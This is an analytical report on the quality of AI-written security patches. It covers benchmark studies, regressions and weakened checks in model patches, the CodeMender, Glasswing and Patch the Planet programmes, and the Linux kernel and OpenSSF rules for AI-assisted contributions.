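Because of these interests, statements that hurt the party making them deserve extra weight. 1Password's researchers reported that their graders had missed hundreds of errors, and Trail of Bits warned readers not to treat its own 86% figure as a success rate.

### Which findings survive

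The count of 248 Copy Fail errors is the most reliable result because it comes from a code comparison that anyone can repeat. flyingpenguin accepts this count but rejects the headline figures.

The critique also accepts that the models often patched the path in the PoC and missed a parallel path to the same flaw. Researchers learned this by reading the patches. Team Atlanta and PatchBench both found the same pattern with other models and flaws.

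The finding that wrong guidance does harm probably holds too, although the size of the harm is uncertain. The graders compared patches with the official fix, so they may have been too quick to pass patches that resembled it because they followed correct guidance. But only a large bias would produce the whole drop from 24.7% to 7.4%.

The 26.0% and 4.5% can't be used to estimate how often AI systems succeed or introduce new vulnerabilities, because they depend on unreliable grades, six hard flaws and a mixture of prompts that the researchers chose. The 4.5% is almost certainly too low even for the patches in the study.

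### The October revision

1Password revised the study on 26 October. The new title limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", which addresses the complaint that headlines had applied the result to AI-written patches in general. The overall result is still 26.0%, but the revised announcement puts the results for correct and incorrect information near the top. In it, 1Password says the first phase modelled plausible limits on developers, such as default settings and a restricted budget, and acknowledges feedback that these limits may have held the agents back. Hoodlet helped write the August paper but not the October changes.

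The announcement also describes the researchers' original prediction differently. In August, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected the models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. In October, 1Password said they had expected a success rate above 67%. Both can be true only if the expected failure rate was between 30% and 33%. The results support the August prediction but contradict the October one.

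The revision does less to address the grading. The announcement still leaves out the 65.9% agreement with human reviewers and the error in the Copy Fail answer key. It does include Anthropic's advice to verify patches by running them as well as inspecting them, and to have experts make the final decision. 1Password says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. It has published all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, so other researchers can grade them again with the corrected kernel fix.

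## Patches that stop the exploit but change or weaken the program

In March 2025 the Linux developer Sasha Levin submitted a small clean-up of the kernel's tracing code, which records what the kernel is doing. The patch, which wasn't a security fix, replaced a purpose-built lookup table with the kernel's standard kind. Three months later Levin told a conference that a language model had written all of it, including the description. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Levin had reviewed and tested the code, and gave it as an example of the small, well-defined tasks that models do well.

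The change's official description (Levin, 2025, *tracing*) doesn't mention an AI tool. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who accepted the change, learned of the model's role only from Corbet's article. He commented there that the patch had looked machine-made, but he had trusted it as Levin's own work and would otherwise have examined it more closely. According to Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, the surprise helped start a debate among kernel developers about disclosing AI use.

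A reader of the first article then found a mistake. The old table had a marker, `__read_mostly`, which stores rarely changed data apart from data that changes often and can make it faster to read. The new table lacked the marker, although the kernel offers a version of the standard table that includes it. Levin, who wrote the standard table's code, had also missed this.

The mistake could only affect speed. Rostedt said that speed wasn't critical there and that the marker could probably be removed, but he thought the removal should have been a separate patch, because reviewers can't judge a change they haven't been told about.

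Levin (2012), in *tracing output*, had proposed the same conversion about twelve years earlier and dropped the same marker, and Rostedt had approved it. The model may have learned the mistake from that patch, which was public. One commenter thought a human would have been less likely to make this mistake, but the episode is weak evidence that models are more careless than people. It does show how an unannounced change can get past two experts.

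A security patch can do damage beyond the reported flaw. It can cause a regression by removing a function or changing behaviour that other code relies on, or a weakening by adding or loosening a security condition.

### Lost functions and broken callers

In the 1Password study, about a fifth of the patches fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour. *1 in 5 AI-Generated Security Patches That Pass Tests Still Break Production* gives examples from another benchmark, SCA RemBench, in which three AI coding tools patched known vulnerabilities in 25 open-source repositories.

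One patch to Express.js, a toolkit for building websites, replaced some helper functions with empty stand-ins. The tests still passed because none of them checked those functions, but the program no longer read the parameters in web addresses correctly. Users would have seen wrong results without an error message.

A patch to quic-go, a networking library for the Go language, broke the code that called it. Go programs often identify a problem by comparing the error they receive with a known value, called a sentinel. The patch used a sentinel from a different package. The code compiled and the tests passed, but the comparison failed at run time, so the program couldn't respond properly to certain network conditions.

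The patch for urllib3, a library that Python programs use to make web requests, had a milder fault. It worked, but it wrapped part of the library in an unnecessary extra class and hid new features that the security update was supposed to make available.

These examples are more useful than the article's "1 in 5" headline, which seems to come from an average combined score of about 82 out of 100 for compatibility, correctness and precision. That average doesn't mean that 18% of the patches were broken, because every patch could have lost 18 points for small faults, or a few could have failed completely.

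In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous (2026) looked for broken callers on a larger scale, using a tool that compared code structure to find changes that could break programs relying on the code. The study covered 7,191 pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents and 1,402 from people, all for Python projects. Agents made such changes less often than people overall, in 3.45% of their pull requests. The agents' rate was higher for routine upkeep, at 9.35%, and for refactoring, at 6.72%. Refactoring, which includes Levin's kernel change, is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. Comparing structure alone would probably not reveal the quic-go mistake, because the patched code still returned an error where callers expected one.

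### New vulnerabilities in agents' bug fixes

SWE-bench is a collection of issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects, each paired with the developers' own solution. Most of the issues are unrelated to security. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) uses the collection to measure how often ordinary AI-written fixes accidentally introduce vulnerabilities.

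The researchers had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, write patches for all 21,294 issues. For the 2,294 issues in the benchmark's test set, they also examined patches from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model added in a later revision, and published patches from four agents. They ran three scanners (CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit) on each changed file before and after the patch. These tools look for risky patterns in source code without running it. The researchers kept only new warnings in files where at least two scanners had raised one, and one researcher checked each warning by hand.

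| Who wrote the patches | Issues | Issues with a new vulnerability | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 131 (0.62%) | 135 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 (0.06%) | 12 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 11 (0.48%) | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 8 (0.35%) | 9 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 (0.17%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 (0.13%) | 3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 (0.13%) | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 (0.09%) | 2 |
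| Developers | 2,294 | 2 (0.09%) | 2 |

Llama did far worse than the developers. GPT-5.4 nano and three of the four agents did almost as well as the developers, and differences of one or two issues could easily be chance. The fourth agent, OpenHands, did badly mainly on three issues, which accounted for 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities. Its patch for one of these issues was more than 500,000 lines long.

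The comparison also favours the developers, because the projects had accepted their patches, while nobody had reviewed the AI-written ones. The AI totals appear to include patches that didn't solve the issue, which a project might have rejected. The four agents solved only 22% to 34% of the test issues.

The elevenfold gap between Llama and the developers depends heavily on how the researchers filtered the scanners' warnings. Before filtering, the scanners had raised 1,440 new warnings about Llama's patches and 1,398 about the developers'. When the researchers reread 60 of the discarded warnings, six pointed to insecure code, four of them in developers' patches. If just 1% of the discarded warnings were real, the ratio would fall from eleven to about six. The raw totals may not be exact, since the paper's separate counts for the three scanners add up to 1,105 for the developers, not 1,398.

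Scanners also have trouble detecting the removal of security checks, the most worrying kind of weakening. They are built to recognise dangerous operations, such as running untrusted text as code. A patch that deletes a login check adds no such operation, so a scanner may well report nothing. The true rates could therefore be higher for both models and people, and the study can't show whether models remove checks more often than people do.

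In one case, Django, a toolkit for building websites, had a bug that produced invalid database queries for some rules about sorted data. The developers' fix removed the sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and wrote the query by hand, putting column names into it unchecked. This could have solved the original problem, but an attacker able to influence those names could have altered the query. In another case, Llama was asked to strengthen password protection, but it added a scheme weaker than the project's existing one and a password check based on MD5, an old algorithm that makes passwords much easier to guess.

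Vulnerable patches tended to change more files. OpenHands' vulnerable patches changed an average of 344 files, compared with 11 across all its patches, and Llama's changed 1.7, compared with 1.3. A patch that changes unusually many files therefore deserves a closer look. The method may explain part of this pattern, though, because a patch that changes more code has more chances to trigger warnings from the two scanners.

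Later studies look at pull requests that agents sent to real projects. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), agents' security patches often repeat a few weaknesses, such as injection flaws, which let an attacker's text act as a command, and inefficient text-matching patterns. Projects still merged many of these patches, and often rejected others for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests. The study does not directly compare agents' patches with human security fixes.

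*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) attributes most of the differences in security warnings between agents to how much code each agent changed. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.53% of what it calls silent pull requests caused no net change in a project's number of vulnerabilities, but this would include a patch that removes one vulnerability and adds another. On deliberate weakening, *When “Correct” Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed that a patch can pass every test and still contain a vulnerability.

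### Comparing a web application before and after

Many web applications have no usable test suite, so it is easy to miss features that a patch has broken. Wang and Meng try to solve this in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing* by testing the patched version against the old one. Their system, SlicePatch, uses a language model to patch applications written in PHP, the language behind most websites.

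SlicePatch first replays the PoC. If the patch stops it, the system starts two copies of the application, one vulnerable and one patched, and sends both the same varied requests. The patch must meet three conditions:

- No variant of the attack works on the patched copy.
- The patch causes no syntax errors or fatal errors.
- Both copies give the same response to harmless requests, meaning the same status code and the same page, ignoring details such as timestamps.

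If a patch fails, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again. In the evaluation, the comparison ran for an hour per patch, and the researchers reviewed the successful patches by hand.

SlicePatch was tested with seven models released in 2024 and 2025 on 96 known flaws in 12 applications. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each fixed 91 of the flaws, and the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed 66. Without the comparison step, GPT-5 fixed 80.

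SlicePatch rejected 7,002 patches from the seven models, including 2,500 that stopped the PoC. Of those 2,500, 1,046 changed responses to harmless requests, 862 contained syntax errors and 592 left a variant of the attack working. A syntax error can stop an exploit by preventing the page from running. Two models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, produced 94% of the patches that changed harmless responses, while GPT-5 produced one.

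Wang and Meng write that without the comparison, over a third of "seemingly correct patches" would have passed. But their figure is the share of rejected patches that had stopped the PoC. The share they describe happens to be similar for GPT-5, with 52 of roughly 143 patches that stopped the PoC failing the comparison, assuming one accepted patch for each flaw the model fixed.

The comparison rejected correct patches in three known cases, involving OpenEMR, which manages medical records, and phpMyAdmin, which manages databases. Some test requests changed permissions or database settings, and a change could succeed on one copy of the program and fail on the other. The two copies then gave different responses for reasons unrelated to the patch.

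In the third case, a bad patch passed the test. The vulnerable script in the photo gallery Piwigo also handled logins, and a syntax error in the patch stopped anyone from logging in. The testing tool spent the whole hour trying to log in, found no vulnerability and reported success. Wang and Meng changed the tool to treat repeated login failures as a failed patch. Any automatic test needs a similar check that the program still works, because breaking the program can also stop an exploit.

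SlicePatch also concentrates on the page and parameters that the PoC used. This makes it good at finding variants of the known attack, but it would probably not detect that a patch had removed a security check elsewhere in the application.

### When a correct fix should change the response

SlicePatch treats the old version's responses to harmless requests as correct. This assumption suits the flaws Wang and Meng tested, which all let an attacker insert database queries, page scripts or system commands into a request. A good fix for such a flaw usually doesn't change the responses to harmless requests. The low number of false alarms may not carry over to other kinds of flaw.

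Django's invalid queries show the problem, although they came from an ordinary bug. The old version returned an error for a legitimate request, and the developers' fix made the request work. A comparison with the old version would report this fix as a regression but pass a patch that left the error in place. It would also have reported a correct fix for mruby as a regression.

Sometimes a correct fix has to remove a feature that people legitimately use, as Log4j 2.16.0 did with lookups in messages. An automatic comparison would correctly flag the difference, but it can't determine whether the added safety is worth losing the feature.

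Unlike PatchBench, a maintainer may have no reference patch to compare with. The maintainer can instead ask whoever submits the patch, whether a person or an AI system, to say in advance which behaviour should change and why, then check those changes and investigate any others. Rostedt's request for a separate patch would have served much the same purpose.

A patch can also damage a program even when the outputs being compared match. OpenHands' handwritten query might have returned the right answer for every ordinary column name, and comparing outputs would not have revealed the marker missing from Levin's table.

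## Glasswing, Patch the Planet and CodeMender: AI-written fixes sent to maintainers

Rostedt accepted a patch without knowing that a model had written it. Three large programmes now send AI-written fixes or reports of AI-found flaws to hundreds of open-source projects, and people check at least some of the work before a maintainer sees it. The programmes divide the work differently, so their totals measure different things.

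| Programme | Who writes the patch | Who checks the work before the project gets it | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender (Google DeepMind) | An AI agent | Google's own staff | 72 fixes accepted by October 2025 |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | The maintainers | Outside security firms, for some of the flaw reports | 629 flaws patched by 2 November 2026 |
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI and Trail of Bits) | Engineers using AI models, or the maintainers | Trail of Bits' engineers | 472 fixes merged |

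### CodeMender

In October 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests it. Open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code, had accepted 72 of its security fixes in the previous six months.

The published checks go well beyond replaying a PoC. According to Particle News, which summarised the announcement, CodeMender analyses code with and without running it, and uses fuzzing, differential testing and solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. A second AI agent criticises each patch, and human researchers were reviewing all of them at the time. Together, these checks provide nearly every kind of evidence anyone could gather about a patch for a new flaw. But a count of accepted fixes doesn't show how many patches failed these checks, or how many passed them and were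 still wrong.

CodeMender also rewrites code that has no reported flaw. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert checks that the program stays inside its memory buffers. DeepMind says these would have blocked the exploit for CVE-2023-4863. The checks don't depend on guessing what an attacker will send, so they should also stop variants of the exploit wherever the annotations apply. A failed check stops the program, though, so an attacker may still be able to crash it.

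In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source software. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, describe the process:

1. OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ program and passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender.
2. CodeMender explores several explanations in parallel, settles on a root cause and writes a patch.
3. The system tests the patch in an isolated environment. The program must compile, no longer crash and still pass its functionality tests.
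4. A Google engineer reviews the patch.
5. The service attaches the patch to the flaw report, and the maintainers decide what to do with it.

Team Atlanta's experiment used much the same automatic checks, and about a fifth of the patches that passed them in the best configuration were still wrong. CodeMender's other checks may catch some of those, and the engineer may catch more. But Kilian and Ingram describe the engineers' review as a temporary measure for the beta phase. It would be useful for Google to publish, before ending the review, how often the engineers rejected a patch that had passed every other check.

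C and C++ projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz get the patches automatically unless they opt out. Google checks each project's rules first and sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken maintainers more time to review than they were worth. They don't say how many of CodeMender's patches maintainers have merged through OSS-Fuzz, and the figure of 72 is more than a year old.

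### Glasswing's disclosures and patches

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that companies could use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also runs its models on open-source code and reports the flaws they find to maintainers, who write and release the fixes. Some of those maintainers may well use AI to write the fixes, but Anthropic's total of patched flaws doesn't separate AI-written fixes from the rest.

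A post on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for 22 May. The November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, known to be patched | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

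The patched share doubled, but the number of flaws without a known patch tripled because Anthropic reported flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them. VulnCheck, a security company, found a similar gap in between, about five months into the project. It counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported without a confirmed fix. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 entries. If the ledger and the dashboard count fixes the same way, about two thirds of the 629 patches arrived in roughly the last two months.

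Some of the gap is due to delay. Anthropic follows the usual convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, and many of the reports in the November total were recent. Maintainers are also overloaded. According to a report on longform.social, several told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down so they had time to design patches.

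Maintainers seem to have prioritized the serious flaws. According to the same report, they had patched 75 of about 530 flaws rated high or critical, or 14%. If those 530 are among the 1,596, maintainers had patched only about 2% of the rest.

Not every report describes something a maintainer should fix. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real, including some that had already been reported and some that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Only 1,862 of the disclosed flaws had gone through this review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases at their request, and warns that these may include false positives. Nobody knows how many of the 4,458 reports without a known patch need one, so the 12.4% patch rate is a poor measure of how well maintainers are coping.

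The security writer Bruce Schneier found the lack of patches "weird" and suspected that something was wrong with the data. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The ledger partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding, a code computed from the details, so that outsiders can later check that the details haven't changed. Until the disclosure window closes, though, they can't judge whether a finding is real or serious. The delay and overload would explain a low patch rate even if the data were sound, but Schneier is right that outsiders have to take most of the numbers on trust.

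Anthropic can also count a flaw as patched when the fix is incomplete. Its glossary defines a flaw as patched upstream once "a patch has landed after the report was sent". Under this definition, the incomplete fix in Log4j 2.15.0 would have counted as a patch for Log4Shell. A flaw can also count as patched when the fix covers only the input in Anthropic's report.

The dashboard has a few leads on possible incomplete fixes. Four findings on its public list have two CVE numbers each, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the encryption library wolfSSL, the operating system FreeBSD and the industrial communications library open62541. A second number can mean that the first fix missed something, or that one report covered two bugs. The FreeBSD finding probably covered two bugs, because its title names two. Someone would have to read the fixes to explain the other three. Another entry describes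 a way past the SSRF check in Mastodon, a social network, which is the kind of check that took Roundcube's developers four attempts.

### How Patch the Planet divides the work

OpenAI and Trail of Bits began Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help maintainers with fixes as well as reports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review the models' findings before maintainers see them, then develop patches and tests with the project. Each selected project gets an engineer for a week.

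The models do much of the searching for bugs. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library. In under a day, the model built a set of fuzzing tools that Trail of Bits thinks would have taken an expert two or three weeks. The company's engineers also had Codex search for variants of flaws that already had CVE numbers. Codex found new variants, which is further evidence that older fixes left related flaws in place.

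People still have to decide which findings matter, because without guidance the models rated everything as critical. A project's own description of which attacks it tries to prevent helped a great deal. The description for PyCA, a group of Python cryptography libraries, sharply reduced false positives. Trail of Bits concludes that the most demanding part of security work is now everything after discovery, including writing a patch that a maintainer will accept.

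### What maintainers accepted and what they wrote themselves

Trail of Bits announced that projects had merged 37 of 64 pull requests in the first week, and described these as patches its team had brought. Its detailed list, on a separate page (Trail of Bits, 2026), shows that maintainers wrote nine of the 37 themselves. Eight are fixes to aiohttp, a Python networking library, written after Trail of Bits reported the flaws privately, and the ninth is in the Go library go-jose. At most 28 of the merged patches therefore came from the programme.

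Several of the 28 weren't security fixes either. They included a new feature for RustCrypto's number library and tools that automatically check python.org's code. Trail of Bits says its best contributions were arguably neither bug fixes nor security fixes. The public list also undercounts the work, since several projects accept reports only through private channels.

The aiohttp maintainers merged all eight of their fixes within hours. They evidently benefited most from good reports, since they knew the project and could write the code quickly. Another project, apparently the Go language, asked Trail of Bits to send only issues and no patches. All 18 issues listed for Go were still open on 22 June. Refusing patches gives maintainers more control over their code but leaves them to write every fix.

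Trail of Bits' running total is now much larger, at 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases and 679 written patches. Maintainers have merged 472 of the patches (70%) and have yet to decide on the other 207. These two groups account for all 679 patches, so the count includes none that maintainers refused. Refused patches may have been dropped from the total, so the true acceptance rate could be lower than 70%.

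The figure of 1,376 issues supposedly awaiting a patch has a similar problem. In a slightly earlier version of the count, Trail of Bits noted that its total of reported issues includes reports closed during triage, the sorting of real flaws from false ones. The number awaiting a patch is that total minus the patches written, so it presumably includes some reports that need no patch. The count therefore probably overstates the backlog, and because it leaves out refused patches, it may also overstate the programme's success.

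Maintainers' comments on the programme's website are positive. One says the findings came with working patches that "only needed minor tweaks", and others praise the accuracy of the reports and the added tests. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so the comments can't show how common such satisfaction is. But several maintainers contrast these reports with the poor AI-generated ones they usually get, which suggests that experienced engineers make a difference.

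### The freenginx patches

freenginx is an independent continuation of the web server nginx. By 22 June, Trail of Bits had reported eight problems in it. The project had fixed five, and Trail of Bits had offered patches for the other three, all still open. It lists no merged patch of its own for freenginx, so the maintainers probably wrote the five fixes themselves.

One of the open patches was for the part of freenginx that runs Perl code. Perl counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of data and frees the data when the count reaches zero. freenginx held on to some functions without adding to the count, so Perl could free a function that the server was still going to call. A patch has to raise and lower the count correctly on every path through the code. If the count ends up too low, Perl can still free a function too early, and if it stays too high, Perl never frees the memory.

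On 7 July the project released version 1.31.3. In the release notes, freenginx (2026) thanks an engineer at Trail of Bits for four of the fixes, including one in the Perl module. It also thanks Mierczuk and Hoodlet of 1Password, but only for the Perl module fix. The notes don't identify whose patch the project used.

A month later, Mierczuk and colleagues used two Patch the Planet patches as the case study in their paper. They argue that their testing tool would have helped defenders see the patches' limitations. The credit in freenginx's notes suggests that the Perl patch was one of the two. Trail of Bits' public reply focused on how the researchers ran their experiment. 1Password's later revision of its announcement doesn't mention freenginx.

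According to flyingpenguin, a critic of the 1Password paper, the freenginx maintainers released their own fix instead of one from Trail of Bits, and their fix contained a crash that a client could trigger. Anyone able to connect to an affected server might have been able to disrupt it. flyingpenguin attributes the finding to the paper.

freenginx's release notes neither confirm nor rule out the crash. The thanks to 1Password would fit the story if its researchers had reported the crash in time for the maintainers to correct it before the July release. But they could equally have earned the credit by pointing out a problem in the offered patch. Until the maintainers or Trail of Bits say more, the crash is plausible but unconfirmed.

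If the episode did happen, it reflects badly on both sides, because experts at a security company offered a patch with limitations and maintainers who knew the code well replaced it with one that crashed. It would also be a good reason to test the maintainers' own fix in the same way as the patch they rejected.

The same release notes show how hard it is to spot a failed fix afterwards. In version 1.31.1, from May, freenginx fixed a crash in the module that converts text between character sets. Version 1.31.3 fixed a crash described in the same words. The first fix may have been incomplete, or the module may have had two separate bugs. Like Microsoft's second Windows Shell advisory, the later entry doesn't mention an earlier fix.

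### Merged fixes that later fail

None of the three programmes' published totals counts merged fixes that were later bypassed or reverted. Anthropic marks some ledger entries as withdrawn, but that label applies to findings, not fixes. Trail of Bits' running total has no column for regressions in the patches maintainers accepted.

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases in 2026, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. In Google's process, one AI agent proposes several fixes, another picks the best, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. This resembles the selection method that worked well for Team Atlanta. Google's browser team also hasn't published how many fixes it had to revert or how many proposals the second agent rejected.

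Li and Paxson estimated that at least 7% of human-written security fixes are incomplete. As a rough guide, that rate would leave about 44 of Glasswing's 629 patched flaws partly open. About 33 of Patch the Planet's 472 merged fixes would be incomplete, or fewer, since some are unrelated to security. The real numbers could be lower if the programmes check fixes better than the projects Li and Paxson studied, or higher if overloaded maintainers review them in a hurry.

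The lack of reported failures is also not yet reassuring, because Patch the Planet has existed for only about as long as developers in that study typically took to complete an incomplete fix. Anthropic is in the best position to find out whether fixes are failing, because it already tracks each finding from discovery to patch in its ledger. It could add a status for flaws whose first fix was not enough.

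## The Linux kernel and OpenSSF: what is asked of an AI-written fix before it is merged

The project that receives a fix from CodeMender or Patch the Planet decides whether to merge it. The Linux kernel has detailed rules for AI-written changes, and its developers rewrote part of them in October 2026.

### A person has to sign

The kernel's leading developers agreed on the outline of the rules at their annual, invitation-only Maintainers Summit in 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they decided that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin, whose undisclosed AI-written change had helped start the debate, wrote the rules. His draft, Levin's *[PATCH v2] docs*, included a notice telling language models to read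 the rules before contributing.

Contributors sign off their kernel patches to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Under *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, an AI agent must never add this sign-off. The person submitting the patch has to review all the AI-written code, check that its licence is compatible, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the patch.

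The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* applies whenever a tool wrote a meaningful part of a change, but not to spelling corrections or mechanical renaming. Contributors should disclose which tools they used, which parts the tools wrote and how they tested the result. They must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Maintainers can treat the patch like any other, ask for extra tests, review it later than human work or refuse it outright.

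Contributors should also include their prompts, or a summary of them if the session was long. This could be particularly useful for security fixes, because wrong guidance did a lot of harm in 1Password's study, and a reviewer who sees the prompt can check whether it pointed the model to the wrong cause.

The developers of QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, took the opposite view in June 2025 and adopted a policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. QEMU contributors sign the same certificate as kernel contributors, and the developers doubted that anyone could honestly sign it for code whose copyright status was so unsettled. The policy still let people use AI for debugging and analysis, so an AI system could help find a flaw in QEMU, but a person had to write the fix. A ban like this avoids AI-written patches with hidden gaps, but it leaves maintainers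 with all the writing, and people write incomplete fixes too.

### The rise and fall of a disclosure tag

The kernel's original rules also called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the model in the permanent record of each AI-assisted change. In July 2026, Corbet circulated Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten this to "Assisted-by: LLM" (Corbet, 2026, *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). Brauner argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. The shorter form appears in a later version of the kernel documentation.

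Few people used the tag in either form. In a related discussion, Corbet counted it on 706 changes in an early test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Another developer, quoted in a reply from Lorenzo Stoakes, thought the rule penalised honest contributors and so gave them a reason to stop disclosing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected to removing the tag because he already found it useful. Maintainers in the same thread said they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how soon, though at least one of them didn't need it in a tag.

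At the next summit, in Prague on 8 October, the developers agreed to drop the requirement. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle (about 10%) carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now used language models. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, thought many were ashamed to admit it. The developers suggested that contributors describe their AI use in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

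Levin posted the change to the rules the next day, and Kroah-Hartman now supported it. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, argued that the project should state its expectations even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should give up compilers as well. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Torvalds thinks what matters is whether developers understand their code. The change would remove the tag but keep the broader guidelines on disclosure. It hadn't been merged when Linuxiac reported on it on 16 October, but the current rules no longer mention the tag.

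Asking contributors to understand the patches they submit is sensible, but it's a weaker safeguard than Torvalds suggests. Levin knew the code behind his AI-written 2025 change very well and still missed what the model had dropped.

A critical blog post, LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether a language model introduced them. This is a loss for anyone trying to find out whether AI-written fixes fail more often than human ones, which Terra's count of broken fixes couldn't show. The tag for AI-assisted patches wouldn't have shown it either, because at 10% compliance most of those patches were probably untagged, and comparing the tagged and untagged groups would have revealed very little. Cover letters may give researchers better information if contributors write them honestly, but someone will have to match them to the code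 afterwards.

### What the kernel asks an AI assistant to do

The kernel's rules also give a nine-step procedure for an AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug. The table covers the steps most relevant to the quality of the fix. Kernel developers call a proof of concept a "reproducer".

| The assistant must | Failure this guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Try to make a reproducer for any bug that isn't trivial, and stop if the bug looks unreal | False reports that waste maintainers' time | Some real flaws are hard to reproduce |
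| Write a fix | Reports that leave all the work to the maintainers | The assistant may find flaws it can't fix |
| Compile the fix, then replay the reproducer or repeat the whole analysis | Fixes that don't work at all, like Microsoft's JScript patch of September 2019 | Variants and regressions |
| Explain the problem and the solution, and add a "Fixes" tag | Unexplained changes, and failed fixes that nobody can trace | The explanation may be wrong |
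| List anything it couldn't build, test or reproduce | Untested patches that look tested | Tests that ran but were too weak |
| Leave the sending to a person | Patches that nobody answers for | The person may not read closely |

The "Fixes" tag identifies the earlier change that caused the bug. If developers used it consistently, researchers would avoid much of the trouble that Li and Paxson had in counting failed fixes.

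The procedure is weakest where the assistant checks its own fix. Replaying the reproducer overstated agents' success on PatchBench. Without a reproducer, the assistant can repeat its analysis, but then the model that wrote the patch also judges it. The nine steps don't require the assistant to look for a variant, run the existing tests or check whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the kernel. Other kernel documents, which the assistant has to read first, cover testing in general, and a maintainer can ask for more.

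The rules also state that, except in a few very rare cases, an assistant able to find a bug can fix it. This claim is more optimistic than the evidence supports. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found more flaws than they could patch, and every agent failed on almost a third of PatchBench's tasks. Today's models are better, but requiring a fix may still produce patches in cases where the assistant would have done better to only report the flaw.

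The same step recommends writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model can still draw on its earlier reasoning. That may well help when the reasoning was right. But if the model misunderstood the cause, the mistake stays in its context, much as it would with a misleading prompt. An easy test would be to have the same model fix the same flaws with and without its earlier reasoning.

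### OpenSSF's advice

The kernel's procedure applies to one project, but the Open Source Security Foundation's 2026 guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, is written for all of them. In a chapter warning readers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, Wheeler requires a fix to close the whole vulnerability, introduce no other and leave the program working as intended. This is nearly the same standard as the one drawn from Gu and colleagues and Stone. FreeType's 2014 patch failed the first condition, and the AI-written PHP patch failed the third.

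Wheeler compares AI systems to junior developers. The systems write straightforward code well, especially when the fix changes only one line or a few neighbouring lines and someone has told them what needs fixing. They do worse when the fix depends on knowledge of the particular project. The Wireshark patches in Team Atlanta's test, which trusted the wrong length value, are consistent with this. The comparison is also fairly encouraging for ordinary maintenance, since most human security fixes are small.

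Wheeler's claim that AI tends to write insecure code because it learned from insecure code is less well supported. Most of the AI systems that Sajadi and colleagues tested on ordinary bug fixes did almost as well as the developers.

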